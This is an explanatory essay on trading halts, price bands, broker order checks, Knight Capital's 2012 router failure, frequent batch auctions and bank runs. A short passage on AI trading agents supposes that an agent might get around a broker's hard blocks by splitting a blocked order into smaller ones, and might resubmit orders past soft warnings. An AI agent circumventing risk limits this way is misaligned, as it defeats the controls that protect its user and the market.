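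The SEC approved a revised rule for market-wide trading halts on 31 May 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. If the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from its previous close before 3:25 p.m., all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any hour closes the market for the day. The index was down by more than 8% at its low in 2010, so the revised rule would have stopped trading. These thresholds still apply, and falls that large are rare. On 5 November 2026 the index closed down 4.36%, its largest daily fall since April 2025, according to *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安* (2026) from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞.

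### Pauses for single shares

Halts for the whole market do nothing for a single share that collapses on its own, as Accenture's did. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the exchanges began to pause single shares too. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every exchange, so orders could no longer flow from the New York exchange to emptier ones during a pause. But the rule acted only after a trade had gone through, so it could not prevent the trade that triggered it, such as the sale of a $40 share for $30 because someone mistyped an order.

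Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced this rule between April 2013 and May 2014, blocks such trades before they happen. The exchanges run it jointly, and the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the current version. Software sets a reference price by averaging the prices of a share's trades over the past five minutes, and updates it when the latest average differs from it by at least 1%. Nobody may trade outside a band around the reference price. For shares above $3 in the largest companies, and for heavily traded funds, the band is 5% either way. Most other shares above $3 have a band of 10%, and cheaper shares have wider ones. The 5% band doubles for the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

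Suppose a large company's share has averaged $40 over the past five minutes, so it may trade only between $38 and $42. At 11:00:00 a seller sells to every buyer bidding $38 or more and still has 5,000 shares on offer at $38. The next buyer is bidding $37.80, which is outside the band. The share is now in a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all 5,000 shares at $38, or the seller cancels the order, trading continues. If any of the offer is left at 11:00:15, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which every other exchange must also observe. Orders collect during the pause, and at 11:05:15 the listing exchange holds an auction. If the auction price is $37, that becomes the new reference price, and the band moves to between $35.15 and $38.85.

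Under this rule, a share trading around $40 can't suddenly sell for a cent, but it can still lose most of its value without a pause if it falls gradually. When a price falls steadily, its five-minute average lags it by about two and a half minutes. At 1.5% a minute, the price stays about 3.7% below the average. The reference price can be 1% out of date, so the price is at most 4.7% below it. The share never reaches the edge of its 5% band, yet after an hour it has lost about 60%. Limit Up-Limit Down therefore limits how fast prices move, to a speed people can follow.

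The operating committee counted 97,195 limit states in 2025. Only 11% of them turned into pauses, for a total of 10,763, or about 43 on an average day. In the rest, orders cleared from the edge of the band within 15 seconds, too fast for anyone to have studied the company. About 65% of the pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. The committee saw no need to adjust the bands, and the exchanges made no substantive changes to the rule in 2025.

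These figures show how often the rule is triggered, but not whether it helps. In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (2017), SEC economists Moise and Flaherty compared the new rule with the simpler one from 2010. They found fewer pauses in the largest companies' shares and more in smaller companies' shares. They also found no drop in clearly erroneous trades, which the new bands should have prevented. Their data showed which trades exchanges had cancelled but not why, so cancellations for other reasons may have hidden an improvement.

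### The morning of 24 August 2015

Limit Up-Limit Down had handled trouble in single shares for over a year before almost everything fell at once on the morning of Monday 24 August 2015. After sharp falls abroad, the fund SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35 and had regained its opening price by 9:40. In *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a study for the New York Stock Exchange, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) counted 1,278 pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day.

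The 1,278 pauses affected 471 securities, many of which paused more than once. Exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose units trade like shares, accounted for 1,061 of the pauses. On the exchange that lists most of these products, 79 securities paused at least five times each, for a total of 552 pauses.

Pauses in shares could contribute to pauses in funds. A market maker in a fund estimates the fund's value from the prices of the shares it holds, and trades those shares to limit its own risk. When some of the shares stop trading, the market maker can't price the fund well or limit its risk, and may withdraw. If it does, the fund's order book gets thinner, and the next large sell order pushes the fund's price to the edge of its band. A five-minute pause in one share does little harm if related securities keep trading, but that morning hundreds of them were stopping and starting.

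Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared funds that paused with similar funds that did not. Pauses occurred where trading volume jumped and traders withdrew liquidity, and they were more likely in funds that normally moved closely with the S&P 500. The pauses therefore responded to a real shortage of buyers, though this does not show whether they relieved it. ICI, the fund industry's association, maintained that Limit Up-Limit Down had worked and that other trading rules were at fault. Wilson and colleagues thought the pauses had probably reduced volatility somewhat, but that having so many in rapid succession made it harder for prices to recover.

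The rule then made recovery harder, which its designers surely did not intend. The bands were twice their normal width until 9:45, because prices are jumpy at the open, and then they narrowed. A fund could fall 10%, from $50 to $45, at 9:40 without a pause, but if it rebounded quickly at 9:50, it would reach the edge of its band at $47.25. More than 60% of the day's pauses came as prices were rising, and 88% of those came after the bands had narrowed. One market maker told the researchers that prices had fallen quickly and recovered slowly. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, questioned whether trading should pause at all when prices rise, since most investors worry only about falls. However, a price can also jump by mistake, and anyone who buys at the top then loses money.

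Pauses also ended before the new bands were in place, because exchanges could reopen a share without waiting for the central processor to calculate them. The gap usually lasted only milliseconds, too short for any human trader to use on purpose, but Wilson and colleagues found 4,059 trades outside the bands in 453 securities.

The market-wide halt did not trigger, although SPY and the shares in it had fallen by more than 7%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC staff study, explains that the official S&P 500 took each share's price only from the exchange that listed it. Staff at the New York exchange can delay openings and handle them by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 the exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices, so it understated the fall. The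 published index fell by only 5.2% that day, while the same shares at their latest prices on all exchanges were down 8%.

Detection failed the timing condition because the halt could act almost instantly, but its trigger depended on an opening procedure that ran partly at human speed. Late openings do not explain all the trouble, though. The fund QQQ also traded well below the value of the shares it held until 9:37, even though it holds only Nasdaq-listed companies, all of which opened at exactly 9:30.

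### China, March 2020 and Korea

China introduced a market-wide trading halt at the start of January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the market reached the 7% threshold within minutes of reopening after the first stop. The same thing happened before 10 a.m. on 7 January, so the trading day lasted less than half an hour. The halt had triggered on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it, according to an article from MIT Sloan. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

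The two thresholds were too close together. Once the market reopened after falling 5%, a further drop of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had a reason to sell at once. Investors also had other reasons to sell. Chinese shares had been under pressure for months and kept falling after the authorities removed the halts.

US stocks fell to the first threshold on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Three of the halts came within about five minutes of the open. The S&P 500 closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days, so on three of them it ended below the level at which trading had stopped, but it never reached the second threshold of 13%. The six-point gap between the US thresholds seems to have mattered, since China's market fell through its two-point gap almost immediately. It is much less clear whether the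 pauses improved prices. In the MIT Sloan article, the economist Hui Chen wonders whether it was necessary to stop the market so often during a fundamental shock, meaning a real change in what companies are worth.

South Korea has used its halts most heavily in 2026. On 6 November, three minutes after the open, the exchange stopped trading in the shares of its main index, the KOSPI, for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Under the rule described in Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), a fall of 8% that lasts more than a minute stops trading for 20 minutes, and a ten-minute auction follows. A fall of 15% has the same effect, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

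On 28 July the KOSPI triggered the rule at 6,212 and closed at 6,024, down 10.84% on the day, according to Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026). The halt did not reverse the fall, but the index lost only another 3% after it. The exchange had to stop trading again the next day. A 20-minute halt leaves little time to establish why a market is falling, and news agencies gave different causes for the first fall. Xinhua stressed tension in the Middle East and higher oil prices, while the report on Prokerala blamed Chinese competition in AI-related industries.

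The Korean falls, like those of March 2020, had plausible causes in the news. If companies really had become less valuable, nobody could expect a pause to restore their share prices. A fair test of the pause in such cases is whether it reduced pricing errors as the market moved to its new level, and counting halts doesn't measure that.

### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt can also make one more likely. Traders who expect a halt may sell before it begins, and their sales push the price toward the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) showed how it can arise among investors who neither panic nor make mistakes.

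The investors in the model disagree about how much a share will eventually pay. Optimists borrow from pessimists to buy more shares. The debt is tolerable while the market is open, because the optimists can sell some shares whenever the price slips. During a halt they can't sell, and a further fall in the share's value could ruin them before trading resumes. So they try to pay off their debts before the halt begins by selling shares to the pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price. As the price approaches the threshold for a halt, it becomes more volatile, trading increases, and large falls become more likely than large rises.

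Higher volatility alone can greatly raise the chance of a halt. Suppose an index is down 6% with an hour of trading left, and the threshold is 7%. If the index moves at random, the chance that it touches the threshold before the close is about 2Φ(−d/s), where d is the distance to the threshold, s is the typical size of a move in the remaining time, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d and s both at one percentage point, the chance is 32%. If fear of the halt doubles s to two points, the chance rises to 62%, even though there has been no further news. (This is a simpler calculation than the one in the model, where prices and volatility determine each other.)

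In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that the mere presence of a halt tends to lower share prices. The 2024 version reports evidence from real markets that supports the model's predictions. It does not conclude that halts are always harmful, because their overall effect depends on why people trade. Halts make investors worse off when they block useful sharing of risk, but can protect them when they block speculation on mistaken beliefs.

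The market makers whom Wilson and colleagues surveyed about August 2015 described something similar. They said they offered to buy less partly because the S&P 500 was near its 7% threshold and they worried that a halt would leave them holding positions for an unexpectedly long time. That halt never happened, but the prospect of it may have reduced liquidity when it was most needed. This is the market makers' own explanation, and they had an interest in blaming the rules.

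Evidence from ordinary trading data is hard to interpret because prices come close to a threshold only on turbulent days, when volatility would be high and falls would tend to continue with or without a halt. A researcher would have to compare equally turbulent days that had different thresholds, and there are few of those.

There is also a good argument that halts calm markets. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare some falls in share prices to a bank run, in which people rush to withdraw money because others are doing so. Someone who sells only because others are selling may stop if given time to see that nothing is wrong. Bongaerts and colleagues call circuit breakers the standard tool against such runs, but a poorly understood one. Moise and Flaherty found that after a Limit Up-Limit Down pause, prices tend to return to within the bands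 that applied before it. In at least some cases, a temporary lack of buyers had caused the move, and the buyers came back. They might have come back without a pause, but the pause prevented sales at the bad prices in the meantime. E-mini prices also recovered after the five-second trading pause on 6 May 2010.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different halts. An investor with debts has good reason to fear being locked in overnight but little reason to fear a five-minute delay. The magnet effect should therefore be strongest where the threshold is close and the halt is long, as in China, and weakest for pauses in single shares. The low share of limit states that became pauses in 2025 fits this reading, though it does not measure selling that took place before the price reached the band. I think a short pause probably helps when a price falls because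 buyers are briefly missing, but the case for a long halt is much weaker when the price falls on bad news.

### What a pause buys when programs trade

A trading pause can be useful even to programs, which do not need five minutes to read a price or send an order, because it allows orders to collect for an auction. The seller then deals with everyone who sent an order during the pause, rather than only the buyers with orders waiting at a given instant, as in continuous trading. A few seconds may be enough to collect the orders if all the buyers are programs and already know what they are willing to pay.

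On 24 August 2015, many trading firms did not know whether the prices they saw were real. Wilson and colleagues describe automated market makers that usually trade on tiny differences between a fund's price and the value of the shares it holds. When those differences became many times larger than any the programs had processed before, the programs probably treated the prices as data errors and shut down until someone could confirm them. Some firms also reached risk limits that only a person could override. Each firm acted prudently, since strange prices more often come from faulty data than from a real collapse, but together they removed buyers when buyers were needed.

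In these cases the pause gave time to the people who had to check the data and switch their programs back on, but the number of pauses became an obstacle. If 1,000 five-minute pauses are spread evenly over an hour, about 83 are in progress at any moment, and a new one begins every 3.6 seconds. Five minutes is plenty for a trader watching one share, but nobody can investigate securities at that rate.

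A pause is even less useful to a program that follows a fixed rule. The program that sold E-mini contracts in 2010, for example, took no account of price, so a pause would not have stopped it. A more capable AI agent could use the pause to read the news and change its plan. But if many copies of the same agent do this, they may all decide to sell when trading resumes.

Korea has a separate rule, known as a sidecar, for program trading. When futures on the country's 200 leading shares fall by 5% or more for at least a minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes while other trading continues (The Korea Times, *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). Program trading mostly means buying or selling whole baskets of shares by computer, so the rule doesn't cover every automated order.

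The record of 2026 doesn't suggest that program trading was the main problem. On 29 July the exchange suspended program trading at about 10:55 a.m., but the index still fell far enough to trigger a market-wide halt at 12:31 p.m. The report on Prokerala lists individuals as net sellers and institutions and foreign investors as net buyers. Suspending program trading could do little to stop individuals from selling, and might have held back some buyers. The rule also applies when the index rises. On 10 November, two trading days after the tenth halt, The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026) reported a five-minute suspension during a rally. The index was up 4.78% four minutes after the suspension began.

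### From failure to repair

The history of US halts gives a rough measure of how fast this institution learns.

| Failure | Repair | Time since failure |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of 19 October 1987 | Exchanges adopt halts for the whole market, 1988 | About 1 year |
| Flash crash of 6 May 2010 | Five-minute pauses for single shares begin, 10 June 2010 | 35 days |
| Same | Exchanges propose Limit Up-Limit Down, 5 April 2011 | 11 months |
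| Same | SEC approves it, with new market-wide thresholds, 31 May 2012 | Almost 25 months |
| Same | It starts for the largest companies, 8 April 2013 | 35 months |
| Same | It covers all eligible shares throughout the day, 12 May 2014 | 4 years |
| Repeated pauses of 24 August 2015 | SEC approves new reopening rules, 19 January 2017 | Almost 17 months |
| Same | SEC approves an end to double bands at the open, 11 April 2019 | 3 years 7 months |

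The exchanges took five weeks to make a crude fix and four years to make a precise one. Fifteen months after they finished the precise one, the market failed in a different way. They had assumed that shares would get into trouble one at a time, because that was the easiest way to think about what had happened to Accenture. Nobody could test that assumption until many securities fell together, with investors' money at stake.

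Rule changes after August 2015 addressed two of the faults. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) records that other exchanges could previously resume trading ten minutes after a pause began, even if the exchange that listed the share was not ready. They now have to wait for it, unless its systems have broken down, and nobody may trade until the new bands are in place. NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* describes how the listing exchange extends a pause in five-minute steps, widening the range of permitted auction prices each time, until buy and sell orders can be matched. A pause therefore no longer has to end on schedule only for another to begin. NYSE also stopped accepting stop-loss orders, which had once again turned into market orders when few buyers were left.

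Some evidence suggests that the damage was smaller in 2015 than in 2010. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices in 2010, while Wilson and colleagues report that they cancelled very few in 2015. The deliberate design explanation predicts this improvement. But the two days differed in cause and severity, and 657 securities still fell by more than 20% at some point on 24 August. The mismatch explanation better predicts the long delays and the new failure, although Limit Up-Limit Down was designed with fast trading in mind, so its faults were partly design errors.

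More recently, exchanges have tried to put a safeguard in place before a failure. Several plan to offer trading in US shares through most of the night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) adds price bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., which the exchanges expect to start on 6 December 2026. The agency approved the bands on 5 August, 70 days after the exchanges filed the proposal.

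The overnight bands are much simpler than the daytime ones. They stay fixed all night. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the official close and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., and the upper limit is 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closes at $50 and that last trade is at $52, it can move between $40 and $62.40 overnight. Reaching either limit does not trigger a pause. The exchange that lists the share can halt it at its discretion, for instance if orders keep arriving outside the band, and the share then stays closed for the rest of the overnight session.

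A fixed band limits how far a price can move but not how fast, so a share could drop from $50 to $40 in a second and keep trading at $40. Stopping trading depends on someone at the exchange noticing the problem in the middle of the night. The exchanges describe these rules as a first phase and plan to propose permanent ones once they have data from overnight trading. The SEC received no comments on the proposal.

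## Checks on orders and rules that slow trading

Price bands and pauses apply once an order reaches an exchange. By then a faulty program may have sent thousands more, so regulators also require brokers to check orders before sending them. Some economists want to go further and remove the reward for being fastest.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order settling charges against the firm, describes how this happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

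The program was a router, which splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. For a customer who wants 500 shares, a router might order 100 at a time, count the shares bought and stop at 500. An old function in Knight's router, called Power Peg, counted shares this way. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders long after the customer had all the shares if it had been switched on.

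In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed. When the market opened, orders with that setting triggered the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

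Over about 45 minutes, the router traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies, averaging almost 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

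The first sign of trouble had come at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the open, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. 89 minutes would probably have been enough to fix one server, so at that stage the firm could have met the timing condition without automation.

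After the market opened, Knight had almost no time to react. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. If the position grew at an even rate, it passed the limit in less than a second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff left the router connected while they looked for the fault. During the search they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg there as well.

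Missing a server was an ordinary mistake, and not requiring anyone to check the technician's work would be a design error at any speed. The monitoring screen is a better example of the mismatch between human and machine speed. A person can supervise positions on a screen if traders build them up over minutes or hours, but this position grew by about $2.5 million a second.

### What brokers must check

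The United States already had a rule against this kind of failure, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one.

Nasdaq's copy of *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* sets out the checks. Before an order goes out, the broker's controls must reject it if it would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates. Further checks cover legal restrictions, such as a ban on a particular customer trading a particular share.

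Suppose a customer has a limit of $1 million, owns $700,000 of shares and has unfilled orders to buy another $200,000. A new order for $150,000 would bring the total to $1.05 million, so the broker must reject it. If the broker counted only completed trades, the order would pass, and so would any number of others sent before the first one filled. Knight made this mistake by leaving unfilled orders out of the position limits for its trading groups.

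The broker must keep the financial checks under its own direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't loosen them. It must review all the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year by August 2012, but it contains no dollar limits and leaves each broker to build and review its own controls. Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Most of the checks on orders came before the router, and no control compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered. The chief executive's certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error he did not notice. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because some trading strategies elsewhere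 in the firm stopped when they passed a loss limit.

The Knight case is mixed evidence on whether institutions repair weak safeguards before serious harm. The SEC had identified the danger and required a suitable safeguard almost two years before the failure, as the deliberate design account predicts. But Knight had also had an earlier, less costly warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight in October 2013, its first enforcement action under the rule.

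### Kill switches and automatic limits in Europe

European law is more specific about the controls. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, a firm that trades by algorithm must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise it could stop a faulty program only by stopping everything.

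A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, and someone has to decide to use it. The regulation therefore requires alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. At Knight's average rate, five seconds was enough for about 7,400 trades and $12 million of unwanted positions. If an employee had then taken two minutes to understand the alert and stop the router, the positions would have grown by another $300 million, still far less than Knight accumulated in 45 minutes.

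The regulation also requires automatic limits. The table shows how some of them would apply to Knight's failure, though the result would depend on where the firm set each limit.

| Control | Likely effect on Knight's router |
|---|---|
| Maximum size of one order | Little, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares |
| Price collar, which blocks orders too far from the market price | Little at first, because prices took time to move |
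| Maximum number of messages to an exchange | Uncertain, because the router was normally very busy |
| Cap on repeated executions, after which the program stays off until staff restart it | Would stop the loop once it reached the cap |
| Firm-wide risk limit that blocks further orders | Would stop the router once it reached the limit |

Controls that check one order at a time do worst because nearly every order looked normal. The other controls add up what a program has done, which also suits them to high volume, since software can count four million trades as easily as 40.

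A flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022 prompted ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, to coordinate a review in 2024. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built such checks into their trading, but that their practices often diverged and were not always robust. To keep a program caught in a loop from exceeding a customer's order, the briefing advises firms to compare the running total of the small orders with the original order, a check that Knight's router had lacked more than 13 years earlier.

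### Orders from AI agents

In 2026 several US brokers began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists some of them, including Robinhood, which opened share trading to agents on 27 May. Robinhood treats the agents as third-party tools and tells customers that it does not control, supervise or audit them.

The Market Access Rule applies equally whether a person or a program chose the trade, so an AI agent's order must pass the same checks at whichever broker sends it to the exchange. In *Types of AI Agents* (2026), FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, creates no new requirements and reminds firms that its existing rules are meant to be technology neutral. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins has also argued that AI does not need an entirely new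 regime, although he regards the speed at which errors could spread as new.

Some members of Congress are less confident. Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats wrote to Atkins on 23 June 2026 to ask whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on these agents' funding, positions or order size, and whether agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades. Checks on each customer are poorly suited to that second risk. If 100,000 customers' agents each sell $2,000 of the same share, every order is small and within its owner's limit, but together they total $200 million. A broker's overall limit might catch this if all the customers used the same broker, but not if they were spread across many.

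ESMA's briefing goes further than the American statements, although it is not binding. ESMA notes that some firms use reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which ordinary algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human intervention. It says firms should account for the risks of those signals when they set their limits. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. The EU's AI Act does not currently class trading algorithms as high-risk.

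The briefing separates hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader before an order reaches a hard limit. It recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as typing the order again. Retyping makes a person check the order again, but an AI agent can resubmit it with almost no effort, so a soft block would offer little protection unless the warning went to a person. ESMA also notes that traders could get around hard blocks by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones, and a capable agent might do the same while trying to complete its task.

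### The race to be first

Limits on orders leave traders with the same reasons to be fast. The strongest is that a continuous market handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so when news changes what a share is worth, the trader whose message arrives first has the advantage.

The E-mini trades in Chicago, while the fund SPY, which follows the same index, trades in and around New York. When the E-mini rises, offers to sell SPY at the old price are briefly too cheap. The market makers who posted those offers try to cancel them, while other firms try to buy first. If six equally fast firms see the change and one of them posted the offer, that firm has a one in six chance of cancelling in time. Market makers expect to lose most of these races, so they charge everyone a little more by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices.

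In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013, final version 2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim measured the gaps between these two markets. According to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, the median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. Firms had spent heavily on speed, but the profit available from each gap stayed about the same. A firm that was fast enough in 2005 would have been far too slow by 2011, and any safeguard designed around 2005 trading speeds would have become outdated just as quickly.

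The races are hard to count because ordinary trading records leave out losing attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used records of every message sent to a stock exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. In the shares of the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, they found about one race a minute for each share. The most common duration was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, at least 100,000 times shorter than the one second a driver might take to react to a yellow light.

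Each race was worth about half of the smallest price step, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of about 0.005% on trading, or £50 on a trade of £1 million. This is a small amount for any one investor, but they estimate that it adds up to around $5 billion a year for shares worldwide.

### A delay of 350 microseconds

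One response is to delay everyone's orders. IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending them through about 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. IEX receives prices from other exchanges without this delay.

The delay mainly benefits orders whose prices IEX adjusts automatically. Suppose other exchanges show a best buying price of $10.00 and a best selling price of $10.02, and an investor has asked IEX to sell at the midpoint, $10.01. Prices elsewhere then jump to $10.04 and $10.06, moving the midpoint to $10.05. A fast trader sees the jump 50 microseconds before IEX does and tries to buy at $10.01. Without the delay, the trader would get the shares for four cents below the new midpoint. The delay gives IEX about 300 microseconds to move the investor's order to $10.05 before the trader's order arrives.

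An equal delay doesn't protect a market maker who has to cancel an ordinary offer, because the cancellation and the fast trader's order both travel through the coil, and whichever was sent first still arrives first. An exchange could delay only the orders that would trade immediately and let cancellations through without delay. That protects market makers, but it also lets them withdraw an offer after an investor has tried to accept it, so the market can look more liquid than it is.

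### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price. Orders that arrive within the same period count as simultaneous.

Suppose the following orders for a share arrive during one such period.

| Price | Buyers willing to pay exactly this | Sellers willing to accept exactly this | Total demand at this price | Total supply at this price | Shares that could trade |
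|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | 300 | 500 | 300 | 1,200 | 300 |
| $10.03 | 200 | 0 | 500 | 700 | 500 |
| $10.02 | 400 | 200 | 900 | 700 | 700 |
| $10.01 | 0 | 300 | 900 | 500 | 500 |
| $10.00 | 300 | 200 | 1,200 | 200 | 200 |

Total demand at a price includes everyone willing to pay more, and total supply includes everyone willing to accept less. The exchange picks $10.02 because the most shares, 700, can trade at that price. All the sellers asking $10.02 or less sell at $10.02. The buyers who offered $10.03 or $10.04 get the 500 shares they wanted and pay only $10.02. That leaves 200 shares for the buyers who offered exactly $10.02 and wanted 400, so each gets half of what they wanted.

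Now suppose a market maker is offering shares at $10.01 when news from Chicago makes them worth $10.05. If the news comes 40 milliseconds before the auction, the market maker has plenty of time to cancel. Even if it doesn't, several firms will want the shares, and because arriving first no longer helps, they have to outbid one another. That pushes the auction price toward $10.05, so the market maker loses little.

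Speed still matters for news that arrives just before an auction. If one firm is faster than another by δ and auctions are held every τ, the faster firm has an advantage on roughly δ/τ of the news. With a lead of 0.1 milliseconds and auctions every 100 milliseconds, that is only about one news item in a thousand. Halving every trader's reaction time would not weaken the safeguard, which is an advantage over rules that depend on how fast people or programs currently are.

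A tenth of a second is still too short for anyone to react, so batching does not give people time to intervene. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues suggested that batching would make mini flash crashes less likely by increasing the number of orders waiting in the market. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that such crashes were most common where the order book was thin. But an auction with no genuine buyers can still produce an absurd price. Batching also would not have stopped Knight's router, which could have sent new orders to each of the 27,000 auctions that fit into 45 minutes.

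### Lower liquidity and rival exchanges

Some critics expect batching to reduce liquidity. Market makers would have to wait for the next auction to learn whether they had traded and at what price. Those who offset their risk in another market might protect themselves by offering worse prices. Profits from races may also help pay for the services that fast firms provide at other times.

Aquilina and colleagues offer estimates that suggest the opposite. They calculate that ending the races would lower the cost of liquidity by 17%, so a trading cost of $100 would fall to $83. This is strong evidence that the races are expensive but weaker evidence about batching, because data from a continuous market can't show how market makers would behave once they had to trade in auctions.

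The other objection is that traders would go elsewhere. If only one exchange ran auctions, anyone who wanted to trade immediately could use a competitor, where prices would keep changing between auctions. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections and data, which would be worth less without the race. IEX has survived with a delay, but it handled only 2 to 3% of US share trading in its first years as an exchange. The Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading in March 2020. A regulator could keep trading from moving to rivals by requiring every exchange in a country to hold auctions at the same moments, though some traders could still use foreign markets or related products such as futures.

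## Safeguards that need hours or days to work

Stock exchanges have automated many of their safeguards, which now act within seconds. Other safeguards still take hours, days or weeks because somebody has to value a bank's loans, correct and test a program, or find out what went wrong. These slower safeguards fail the timing condition when the harm is complete before those people finish.

### How a bank survives a run

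Customers can withdraw most bank deposits at any time, but banks put most of that money into loans and bonds that take years to pay back. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and holds $10 million in cash and $95 million in loans. If it has to sell the loans in a day, buyers may pay only 80% of their value, or $76 million. The bank can then repay only $86 million, and the last customers to ask get nothing. Anyone who expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first, which can start a run even on a bank that could have repaid everyone eventually.

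Deposit insurance removes the reason to rush to withdraw money. In 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guaranteed up to $250,000 per depositor at each US bank, so a customer with $50,000 had nothing to gain by withdrawing first. This safeguard works however fast a run moves, because it changes what depositors want to do and nobody has to step in during the run. It does little for a company with $10 million in one account, 97.5% of which is uninsured.

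A central bank can also lend cash to a bank in trouble. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, does this through its discount window. The bank pledges loans or bonds as collateral, and the Fed lends somewhat less than their market value, a reduction called a haircut. With a 10% haircut, the bank in the example could raise $85.5 million without selling anything. But the Fed has to value and receive the collateral first, and banks may ask late. Brookings' *What did the Fed do after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* explains that banks are sometimes reluctant to borrow because news of the loan could suggest they are in trouble.

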